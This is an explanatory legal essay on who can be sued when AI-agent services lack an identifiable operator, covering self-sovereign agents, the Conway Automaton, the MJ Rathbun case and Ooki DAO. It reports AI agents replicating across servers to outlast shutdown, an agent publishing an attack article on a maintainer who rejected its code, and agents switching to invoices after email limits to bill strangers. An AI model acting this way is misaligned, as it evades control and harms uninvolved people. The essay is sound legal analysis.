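# Liability for harms from services operated by no identifiable human

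## Services that run without a known human operator, and what an injured user must prove

Liability law determines who pays when one person's conduct or product harms another. Its rules depend on the injured person being able to name someone to sue, such as a driver, a manufacturer or a bank. This is hard with some online services now run day to day by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Outsiders often cannot tell which human is in charge of such a service, or whether anyone is. If the service loses its users' money or wipes their data, they may have a sound legal argument but no obvious person to sue.

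Four roles matter here, and one person may fill several of them. The developer made the model or the agent software. The operator set a particular agent running and can direct or stop it. A funder supplied the money it runs on, with or without a share of the profits or a vote. The host is the company whose servers or platform the agent runs on. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, notes that existing regulation can assign responsibility when the operator is an ordinary company, but treats as unresolved the case of anonymous developers who deploy agents on decentralised infrastructure.

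### Four situations

An operator can be missing in four ways, and the claimant lacks something different in each.

The operator may be a person who runs the agent, pays its bills and could stop it at any time, but whose identity is hidden from users. Cryptocurrency makes this easy because anyone can create a wallet without proving who they are. A wallet is in essence a secret key that moves funds on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies. The ledger shows every transfer, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that nothing on it marks who controls a payment. The claimant therefore needs evidence of who the operator is, and once someone finds the operator, the case is much like any other.

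The operator may have left or died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of speculative design that imagines a 2035 technical standard for bequeathing agents to heirs. Its premise is more realistic than the standard itself, because no blockchain rule checks whether a wallet's owner is alive. The agent therefore keeps running until its money runs out, and restarts if anyone adds funds. One of the paper's fictional heirs has a death certificate, a will and a court order for a parent's agent, but "no address to serve them to". A claimant might well identify the dead operator and sue the estate, but cannot find anyone able to stop the agent. If the fault arose years after the operator's last involvement, it may also be hard to show that the operator did anything wrong.

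Control of a service may be spread among many voters, usually through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO is a group that runs a service through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that execute automatically when their conditions are met. Members vote using tradable digital units called governance tokens. No single member can direct or stop the service, but a majority can. The claimant faces too many possible defendants, many of them known only by their wallet addresses, and must show that holding a token, or voting with it, makes a person liable. The service can also become abandoned if members lose interest and nobody votes.

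Finally, a service may be designed to run without a human operator. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a content-delivery network that a human starts once, with a single server. The software then buys more servers by itself, under economic parameters that each copy inherits from the last. Its makers have tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, as a step before live deployment. Hardware can close off the remaining route to control. Hu and Fangting describe sealed areas of a processor in which an agent generates its own keys, so that no one can extract them, not even the person who deployed it. Still, the person who started the service had full control at that moment and deliberately gave it up, and a claimant will argue that doing so was careless.

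### How such a service keeps running

A service with no operator needs some way to pay for its servers and AI models. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how that could work. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to sustain its own operation, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

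At Level 1, the agent can browse, write code and use online services for long periods, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and payment method. Shutting down the process or revoking its credentials stops the agent.

At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue covers its costs. In shortened symbols, the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues give is

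$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq I + T + H + F + W$$

where R is revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are inference, meaning the running of the AI model (I), outside tools (T), hosting (H), transaction fees (F), and the waste from failed attempts and retries (W). An agent that meets the condition no longer needs a sponsor. It does still depend on a particular host or account, and the host can switch it off however much money it has.

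At Level 3, the agent removes that weak point by renting new servers, copying its keys and memory to them and resuming work there. It persists if it opens new copies faster than hosts and authorities close them. At Level 4, the agent also rewrites its own methods and code when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income, so its developer can launch it and have no further involvement.

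Not all four situations require the higher levels. A hidden operator can run a Level 1 agent for years by paying its bills anonymously, and a DAO can do the same from its treasury. If the operator has died or left, the agent must either break even or draw on money it already has. Only the designed-out service is intended to reach Levels 3 and 4.

Where the earnings go also matters to a claimant. Qu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy may keep its own wallet and all its revenue, all copies may share a wallet set up by the developer, or each copy may pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the sharing and taxing arrangements to come first, since those reward the developer. Both leave a trail of payments to a human who profited, which helps a claimant much more than a fully independent wallet does.

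### The Conway Automaton: promises and earnings

The best-known attempt to build such an agent appeared in February 2026, when the programmer Sigil Wen released open-source software under the name Conway. The project's README file, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes the software as the first AI able to earn its own existence, replicate and evolve, with "No human operator required". On its first run, the software creates a wallet and then works in a continuous loop. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton is supposed to rent a new machine, fund a wallet for its "child" and write the child's first instructions. Built-in rules forbid it to harm, defraud or spam anyone.

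Conway also sells the computing power. *The Fight for Web4* (Peaster and Christopher, 2026) reports that an agent can buy servers and model time there without an account or identity check, using stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency, usually the dollar). It adds that nobody had yet verified whether this works at any meaningful scale.

The README undercuts the claim about operators. A human "creator" installs the software, writes the opening instructions and enters a creator address. The creator can read the logs, add money and audit every change the agent makes to its own code. Someone who runs the program on their own machine can also turn it off, and is therefore an operator in the sense used here.

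The agents also did not cover their own costs at the start. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of automatons were running and that they used up server credits within minutes each time he loaded $1,000. He said he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that a profitable agent has no reason to advertise its method.

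Agents set up to earn money have done poorly in documented cases. A programmer writing as vmxd, in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, relays one user's figures from a 14-day run: 276 completed goals, $39.26 spent on inference, and no income. Much of the work was unsolicited sales proposals. The post does not name the software, but the pitch it describes matches Conway's. Another experimenter gave a different agent 21.5 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) in August 2026 and told it to pay for itself. According to the resulting funding proposal, Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, the agent had gained 1.11 USDC after a month, while its server cost about $10 a day by the experimenter's estimate. It had entered 50 competitions for paid tasks and won two.

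Lack of skill used to be the natural explanation. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cite a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Newer models have since beaten that score. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and described a model that had designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. But skill only makes the work good enough to sell, and the experiments above mostly failed because they lacked customers.

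That reading fits market-wide figures from x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for online services one request at a time. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 advertised services on the Base blockchain to only 811 distinct recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted $639,049 in x402 payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026. That averages about $7.60 for each of the 84,314 sellers, which is less than the Manifund experimenter's server cost per day.

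Some agents may still break even. The x402 figures leave out trading profits and card payments, where Wen's secretive earners would be. Qu and colleagues also reasonably reply that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time, and that costs keep falling. They cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from some 2,000 automated blog posts, but don't say what it cost to run. For now, though, it is safer to assume that someone is funding an apparently ownerless service. That should encourage claimants a little, because they can look for the source of the money.

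An agent that cannot earn money can still do a lot of damage, because it can run on savings and can cause harm without making a profit. A wallet of $300,000 would pay for a $10-a-day server for about 82 years, and even at $1,000 a day it would last most of a year. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a test in which a startup gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers, but they sent 2,797 emails, and two of them billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. One had run into limits on its outgoing email and switched to invoices because the payment company would deliver those itself. When complaints arrived, the startup's staff halted the run and cancelled every invoice. If no operator had been reading the complaints, the bills would have stood.

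### The running example

Later sections test each legal rule against one invented case, so that the results are comparable. The facts are these:

- An AI agent runs a household service that pays users' bills and stores their records.
- It misdirects $2 million belonging to 400 users and deletes their personal files.
- Its wallet holds $300,000.
- Nobody knows who its operator is.
- Fifty holders of governance tokens funded it. Three of them vote, and the largest holds 20% of the tokens.
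- It runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model for anyone to download, and on a rented server.

The average user has lost $5,000, not counting the value of the files. If the users could seize the whole wallet and share it equally, each would recover $750. The remaining $1.7 million in losses has to come from a person or a company. The example doesn't specify where everyone lives because the answer depends on which country's rules apply.

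### What the claimant needs

A user who sues to recover that money needs six things. The details vary between legal systems, but a claim missing any of the six will usually fail or be worthless.

1. A defendant that courts recognise as a person. Humans and companies qualify. So, in many places, does an unincorporated association, a group acting for a common purpose without having formed a company.
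2. Service of process, the formal delivery of the lawsuit to the defendant. A court cannot proceed without it, and in the example the users have no name or address for the operator.
3. A court with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant and the dispute. Courts commonly base it on where the defendant lives or where the harm occurred. The users may be able to sue at home on the second basis, only to find that the defendant's property is abroad.
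4. A ground of liability, which is a legal rule that makes this defendant answerable for this kind of harm.
5. Proof of causation. The users must connect their loss to something the defendant did or failed to do. Qu and colleagues expect this to get harder as an agent copies itself and alters its own workings, because its behaviour may drift far from anything its developer chose.
6. Reachable assets. Some defendants are judgment-proof, with too little property within the court's reach to pay an award.

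An injured user cannot sue the agent itself. According to Qu and colleagues, legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and attribute liability to developers, deployers or operators. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, and software is not a person and so can be neither the agent nor the one it acts for. Courts also could not enforce an order against software, because they enforce orders by taking a defendant's property or punishing disobedience, and software owns nothing in law and has no liberty to lose. The agent has technical control of the $300,000, but the money legally belongs to somebody else or, conceivably, to nobody.

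Legislators could change this. Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of legal personality, comparable to a company's, under which a claimant could sue the agent and a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. They worry that a developer could use this as a shield by giving an agent a wallet with little money in it, sending it out to do something dangerous and letting the liability fall on it. They therefore prefer to make the agent's funds open to seizure while keeping liability for the people who materially enable or benefit from its deployment. In the example, a claimant with a judgment against the agent alone would recover at most 15 percent of the amount awarded.

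Seizing even that much is difficult, since only the holder of the key can move the money. Hu and Fangting observe that control over an unstoppable agent shifts to the businesses around it, including stablecoin issuers, which can freeze tokens. If the $300,000 is in such a stablecoin, a court order to the issuer might keep it frozen while the users argue over who should have it. This would not work for bitcoin, which has no issuer.

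### The grounds of liability

Everything else depends on finding a human or a company and a reason to hold them responsible. Four ideas recur in the cases.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. A claimant could readily argue that a careful operator of the bill-payment agent would have capped the size of payments, kept backups and watched the logs. The case against a funder who bought tokens and never looked at the service again is much weaker, because courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for failing to prevent harm that someone else caused.

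Strict liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. The claimant must still prove harm and causation, but need not show what the defendant should have done differently. This makes strict liability attractive where the workings of an AI model are obscure. Legal systems limit it to particular categories, so the parties instead dispute whether the agent falls within one. The important category here is defective products.

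Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer is liable for an employee who injures a customer in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing careless. The doctrine is hard to apply to an AI agent acting in the employee's place, because it normally requires a wrong by somebody capable of committing one, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. It is more useful between humans, for example where the law makes business partners liable for each other's wrongs.

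When defendants are jointly and severally liable, the claimant may collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose the users have recovered the $300,000 and a court holds all fifty token holders liable for the remaining $1.7 million. If liability is joint and several, the users need to find only one holder who can pay the full amount. If each holder is liable only in proportion to their tokens, the largest owes $340,000, and the users must find the other forty-nine to collect the rest.

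## The MJ Rathbun agent: a harm whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a volunteer programmer. Its operator later made an anonymous public statement. The case is a fairly clear example of a hidden operator, and it is unusually well documented because the programmer investigated it himself.

### The article and the operator's statement

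The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February the agent proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. The agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) records that its first attempt replaced all 52 uses of a slow function and failed the project's automatic checks. The agent cut the change back to three places and reported a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the proposal anyway. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human who understands any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

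The agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It put the article on GitHub's free web hosting and posted a link under the closed proposal. A follow-up post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent posted an apology within the same three days, but the article stayed up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

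For several days nobody claimed the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install without registering, so no company had a list of operators. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed it to get in touch, anonymously if they liked. Shambaugh also worked out from the account's activity log that the agent had run day and night for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours in. No human could have typed every command, but an operator could still have given a single well-timed instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that an operator can easily prompt such an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control.

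The operator came forward about six days after the article appeared. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from someone else, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which is presumably missing a "not", though a claimant's lawyer would certainly ask about it.

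The operator also released the plain-English file that set the agent's personality. It contained the line "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when that line had appeared, since the agent could edit the file. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Better evidence may no longer exist, since Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server.

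### Defamation when no human read the text

To win a defamation case in the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, published it to someone else, was at least negligent about its truth, and caused harm.

A libel claim by Shambaugh would probably fail at the start, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Guesses about a person's motives usually count as opinion, which US law protects. In Weiss's March 2026 interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he did not consider the article libellous, because the untrue parts did not materially defame him. Harder questions would arise if the agent had invented something worse, such as a claim that he took bribes to reject code.

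The operator could count as the publisher of that claim. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that US courts often follow, defines publication as communicating the statement to a third person intentionally or by a negligent act. The operator gave the agent its own accounts, told it to blog frequently and told it not to ask before responding to people. A court could quite easily call that a negligent act. Under the *Restatement*, people are also liable if they know that defamatory material is on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. Courts developed that rule for things like graffiti on a tavern wall, and its application to a blog is less settled. It would suit this case well, though, because it applies regardless of who wrote the text, if the operator knew about it and could have taken it down.

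Fault is harder to prove. A private claimant can point to the operator's carelessness in giving an agent combative instructions and letting it publish without human review. But public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the article had no view on whether it was true. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that correct facts in the newspaper's own files did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for the publication had to have that state of mind. By the same reasoning, accurate information in an agent's memory would not prove that its operator knew the article was false.

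Oddly, a politician would have a weaker case the less attention the operator paid. The Supreme Court partly closed this gap in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), which treats deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. An operator who refused to look so they could deny knowledge might therefore lose, while one who simply didn't bother to look would have a good chance of winning.

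### Finding the person behind the account

A US claimant who does not know the defendant's name can sue "John Doe" and ask the court to allow subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence) to companies that may know the name. Shambaugh told Weiss that GitHub would likely supply an email address, a subpoena to Google might reveal who opened the account, and "maybe you track them down".

Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts examine the strength of the claim before they let a claimant identify an anonymous speaker. The leading test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey appeal in which the software company Dendrite wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The claimant must try to notify the speaker, quote the exact statements, set out a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each part of it. The judge then weighs the strength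 of the case and the need for the name against the speaker's right to stay anonymous. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), where Cahill, a town councilman, wanted to know who had insulted him on a local blog. The court kept the notice requirement, dropped the final weighing, and required the claimant to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to end the case because there is nothing for a trial to decide. Cahill did not have to prove actual malice at that stage, since only the anonymous writer could know about it. He still lost, because the court thought readers would take the posts as opinion.

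That concession would help a claimant against an agent's operator, because the operator holds nearly all the evidence about what they ordered or read. Giving notice would also be easy, since Rathbun's operator was evidently following the discussion. But if the article was only opinion, Shambaugh would still fail either test, and the operator would stay anonymous.

It is less clear how much protection the operator deserves for text that no human wrote. The right to speak anonymously belongs to people, so an operator who relies on it is claiming the article as their own speech. That is hard to reconcile with the defence that they had nothing to do with it. They might reply that they chose to run the blog and that exposure would punish that choice. *Dendrite* and *Cahill* don't settle the point because both concerned human authors.

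If a court allowed subpoenas, GitHub could probably supply an email address, login times and the internet addresses used to log in. The company that rented out the server should have payment details. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did, but this also means more companies may hold a billing record. The messages themselves would be harder to get, because the US Stored Communications Act generally bars email and similar services from giving message contents to private litigants. Delay could also hurt a claim, because companies delete old logs, and in New York and California a defamation claimant has only one year from publication to sue.

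The 400 users in the running example could use the same process, starting with the host of the rented server. They would probably have to meet a lower standard than Shambaugh, since their complaint is about misdirected payments and has little to do with anyone's opinions. In *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), a federal court in New York gave only limited protection to anonymous people accused of sharing music files, because file-sharing involves little expression. But if the operator paid for the server in cryptocurrency under a false name and hid their internet address, the host may have nothing useful to hand over. Proposals for public registers of operators are meant to address this problem.

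### What the host has to answer for

The host is much easier to find than the operator, but US law mostly rules out suing it over text that others publish. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what others post on them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the company was not liable even though the victim had told it about the defamatory posts. Even a judgment against the author may not force the host to remove the text. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a judgment against a reviewer who never appeared in court, but California's Supreme Court refused to make the review site Yelp delete the reviews.

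GitHub would therefore have a strong defence to a claim over the Rathbun article, but it would still have to answer a valid subpoena for account records, since handing them over is not publishing.

The operator might also try to use Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as providers. It covers only information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating the information. The agent is not a person, so the operator could make a better argument by pointing to the company whose model generated the words. The operator would still have to show that instructing the agent and setting it up to publish did not amount to helping create the content, because Section 230 does not protect people from liability for content they helped create.

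In the running example, Section 230 would probably not protect the host, because the users lost money through payments, not through anything the host published. The users would still have to prove that the host was negligent. A company that rents out servers normally has no duty to supervise its customers' software, so the users' best argument would be that the host learned of the losses and kept the server running.

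### When the operator is known

Courts have found it much easier to assign liability when a company put its own name on the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reads the decision as a direct refusal to give an AI system separate standing.

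The tribunal's reasoning about fault is more relevant here. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, without requiring proof that any employee had seen the answer. The same reasoning would support a negligence claim against Rathbun's operator. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada owed a paying customer a duty that a stranger running a blog might not owe Shambaugh.

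A German court went further on 28 May 2026 and barred Google from repeating claims that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had made about two publishing companies. The barred claims, listed in the judgment, LG München I (2026), linked the companies to dishonest practices, including that one publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to avoid identification. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries were in Google's own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

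Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the court held Google directly liable, and finds the court's legal theory more unusual than the falsehood. The ruling is an interim injunction, however, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction, so the court could order Google to stop without deciding whether anyone there had been careless. Such an order would have helped Shambaugh, who had more to gain from the article's removal than from damages, but he would have needed someone to address it to.

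### Attribution without legal status

These decisions fit a broader argument by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the legal technologist John Nay. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates whether an AI system is a legal person from who is responsible for its conduct. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule. The court could then attribute the conduct to people or institutions. In their view, this achieves the practical aims of supporters of AI personhood without giving software legal standing.

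The approach would help with the missing state of mind in the Rathbun case. The agent researched its target, wrote the attack and, in its own blog post, described the result under the heading "Counterattack". A court could treat that as intentional conduct and hold the operator responsible for it. The actual malice rule limits this approach in defamation, because a court that attributed the agent's "intention" to the operator would be imposing liability on a human who lacked the state of mind that *Sullivan* requires. The argument is persuasive in negligence and contract, which have no such constitutional barrier.

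It is less useful to a claimant who cannot find anyone to sue. The law firm Jones Walker, summarising the paper, says responsibility for an agent's conduct could fall on "identifiable" people or organisations, such as whoever built, deployed or used it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) treats identification as the fundamental problem. Its model is the corporation, which gives claimants a registered name to sue and identifiable assets to collect from.

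Legal status for the agent would probably not have solved the problem, because an operator who wanted to stay hidden would have had little reason to register it. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan adds the historical objection that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question and replace. Personhood for an agent with no such human would lack what made the older forms work.

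*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the best case for the other side, by analogy to maritime law. A claimant who cannot reach a ship's owner can often have a court seize and sell the ship itself. Courts could treat an ownerless agent's money in a similar way. In the running example, this would let the users claim the $300,000 in the wallet, if someone could freeze or move it. It would not have helped Shambaugh recover anything, because the Rathbun agent had no known assets.

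Gervais and Nay's argument therefore works well for a hidden operator whom a subpoena can reveal, and Rathbun's operator may well have been one. When the search fails, the harm can still be attributed to other people connected with the agent, but the claimant will tend to sue whoever is easiest to find. In the running example, the token holder with 20% could be sued while the person who started the agent is never identified.

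## Ooki DAO: suing an association with no named members

US regulators first set out a view of DAOs in July 2017, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on an investment fund called The DAO. The fund had raised about $150 million in cryptocurrency the year before, and an attacker then diverted about a third of it. The SEC brought no charges, but concluded that The DAO was an unincorporated organisation that should have registered the sale of its tokens. *Judge Orrick Rules A Decentralized Autonomous Organization May Be Sued* quotes the SEC's definition of a DAO as a "'virtual' organization embodied in computer code". The SEC also thought that voting gave The DAO's scattered, pseudonymous holders little real control. Five years later, another regulator based a lawsuit on the idea that token holders run a DAO by voting.

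### From a company to a DAO

That regulator was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets. Its target began as bZeroX, LLC, a company owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, both residents of Georgia. From June 2019, bZeroX ran a trading platform made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, users put up collateral and borrowed against it to bet on cryptocurrency prices. Someone who expected ether to rise, for example, could open a position worth five times the increase. The company collected roughly $550,000 in fees by August 2021. Its website advertised the absence of identity checks.

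The founders held "administrator keys", which let them rewrite the contracts, pause trading and decide where the contracts' money went. They paused trading several times after apparent thefts. On 23 August 2021 the company handed the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. Kistner told users on a public call that this would make the platform "future-proof". He said that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

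The platform kept running as before. Any token holder could propose a change on the DAO's online forum, and popular proposals went to a non-binding "snapshot" poll and then to a binding vote on the blockchain. People authorised by the DAO then carried out the decision. In this way the holders approved a budget the founders had drafted, and in December 2021 they voted to compensate members who had lost money in a theft.

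### The settlement and the complaint

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders and a lawsuit against Ooki DAO. The founders and the company agreed to pay $250,000, jointly and severally. The founders also had to stop making proposals and voting in the DAO. They neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings, although the judge in the lawsuit later wrote that they had admitted running the platform unlawfully.

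The settlement held Bean and Kistner responsible on two grounds. They had controlled the company until August 2021, and control is a standard basis for liability under the Commodity Exchange Act. For the period after that, the CFTC held them liable as members of the DAO, which was a new basis. It reasoned that the DAO was an unincorporated association run for profit, because it charged fees and had distributed revenue. Each member of such an association owes its debts, as a business partner would. Under this theory, a token holder became a member by voting once on any proposal.

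In its complaint, the CFTC accused the DAO of offering leveraged trading to the public outside a registered exchange, taking customers' orders and money without registering as a broker, and failing to check who its customers were. The agency sued the DAO under the DAO's own name and named no token holder as a defendant.

### The test for an unincorporated association

Because of that choice, the DAO's legal status had to be settled first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains the test in detail in its *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

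A federal court looks first to the law of the state where it sits. In California, an unincorporated association is a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether for profit or not. California courts also ask whether the group acts under a common name and whether fairness requires them to recognise it as a legal entity. Fairness can require recognition when people who dealt with the group say it violated their rights.

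The federal definition is similar. It covers a voluntary group of persons, without a charter, formed by mutual consent to promote a common objective, lawful or not. But a claimant can fall back on this definition only when enforcing a right under federal law, as the CFTC was. The 400 users in the running example would probably sue for negligence under state law, so they would have to meet the state's test.

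### Serving papers through a chat box

Ooki DAO had no address, and the CFTC could find no officer to accept the court papers. On the day it sued, the CFTC submitted them through the DAO website's help chat box, which DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO* describes as an automated assistance bot, and posted a notice on the DAO's forum. It then asked the court to approve this method of service. Judge William Orrick agreed in a brief order of 3 October, treating the DAO as served from the day of the posting (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

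Nobody appeared for the DAO, but four non-parties asked to submit arguments as friends of the court. They were the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and programmers. Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his order, and the CFTC's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Amicus Curiae Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) answered all four in November.

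The groups argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one was like suing the internet. Orrick answered that people had used the keys to control the platform, first through a company and then through a DAO, and that the CFTC could sue the DAO for using them just as it could have sued the company. The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki* (2022) quotes him as saying at the hearing that the CFTC was "suing an entity, not a technology".

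The groups also argued that the holders had not joined by mutual consent, because different people had voted on different things at different times. Orrick replied that the holders needed to consent only to joining, not to each decision, and that anyone who did not want the power could have sold their tokens.

Andreessen Horowitz, defending the DAO, relied on cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations because gangs do not form for lawful purposes. This left the CFTC, which was suing the DAO, to argue that the DAO's purpose was lawful. Judge Orrick agreed with the CFTC, since anyone who follows the rules may legally run a trading platform. His reasoning helps the users in the running example, because paying household bills is clearly a lawful purpose even if the agent does it disastrously.

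The objections to the chat box were more substantial. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had to show that its method would probably reach the token holders who voted. Others said the agency should have identified individual holders, or sued "Doe" defendants and subpoenaed their names. Orrick held that the CFTC could sue the organisation alone, and that service only had to be reasonably calculated to give the organisation actual notice. Holders used the forum to discuss proposals before voting, and the papers had already prompted a debate there, as well as posts from the DAO's Twitter account and a snapshot poll on how to respond. He thought the CFTC's method was more likely to work than a newspaper notice, which courts accept as a last resort even though it rarely reaches anyone.

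At the hearing, the CFTC mentioned that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, which the judge had not known. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) required the CFTC to serve them both before the judge would rule, and on 20 December he declared service complete.

Other claimants can use the same method, but it depended on humans reading Ooki's forum and reacting, and an AI-run service might have no such readers. If the service in the running example has only a help chat that only an AI agent reads, a message there may not notify any person. The users would do better to post wherever the three voting token holders discuss their votes, and to serve any holder they can name. If they can do neither, they could ask the court to allow notice by publication in a newspaper or on a website.

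### Whether voting should make someone a member

One of the CFTC's five commissioners had objected from the start to making people liable because they had voted. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, supported the charges against the company and against its founders as the people who controlled it, and agreed that a DAO must obey the law.

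Mersinger objected partly on the grounds of legal authority. The Commodity Exchange Act allows one person to be held responsible for another's violation if they acted through that person as an agent, knowingly helped, or were in control. It does not list membership of an association as a ground. The CFTC had instead relied on state law, citing two contract disputes and a case about a fall that broke someone's leg. Mersinger thought a rule from private lawsuits could not support government penalties.

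She also thought the line between members and non-members was arbitrary. A token holder who voted on something unrelated to trading law would become liable for all the DAO's violations, while one who forgot to vote would not. Holders would learn never to vote, even for a proposal to start obeying the law. If the CFTC wanted such a rule, she argued, it should have proposed one and invited public comment. It did not need one in this case, because Bean and Kistner were liable for knowingly helping the DAO break the law.

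CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam publicly defended the case a few weeks later. Schwartz (2022), in *'Don't expect a free pass'*, reports his view that the organisers were trying to avoid regulation while soliciting retail customers, and that the agency would have failed at its job if it had not sued. In CoinDesk's *CFTC Chair Behnam on Ooki DAO Case* (2022), he calls the case an example of "clear fraud", although Mersinger had pointed out that nobody alleged any. His defence explains why the CFTC sued the DAO, but does little to explain why voting should decide who belongs to it.

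Orrick did not address the dissent in his December order, but the order comes closer to answering it. He suggested that holders who never vote are members too, since people hold the tokens in order to have a vote. That would remove the arbitrary line but make many more people members. In the running example, three people are members under the CFTC's definition and fifty under Orrick's. If the holder with 20% never votes, they are a member only under Orrick's definition.

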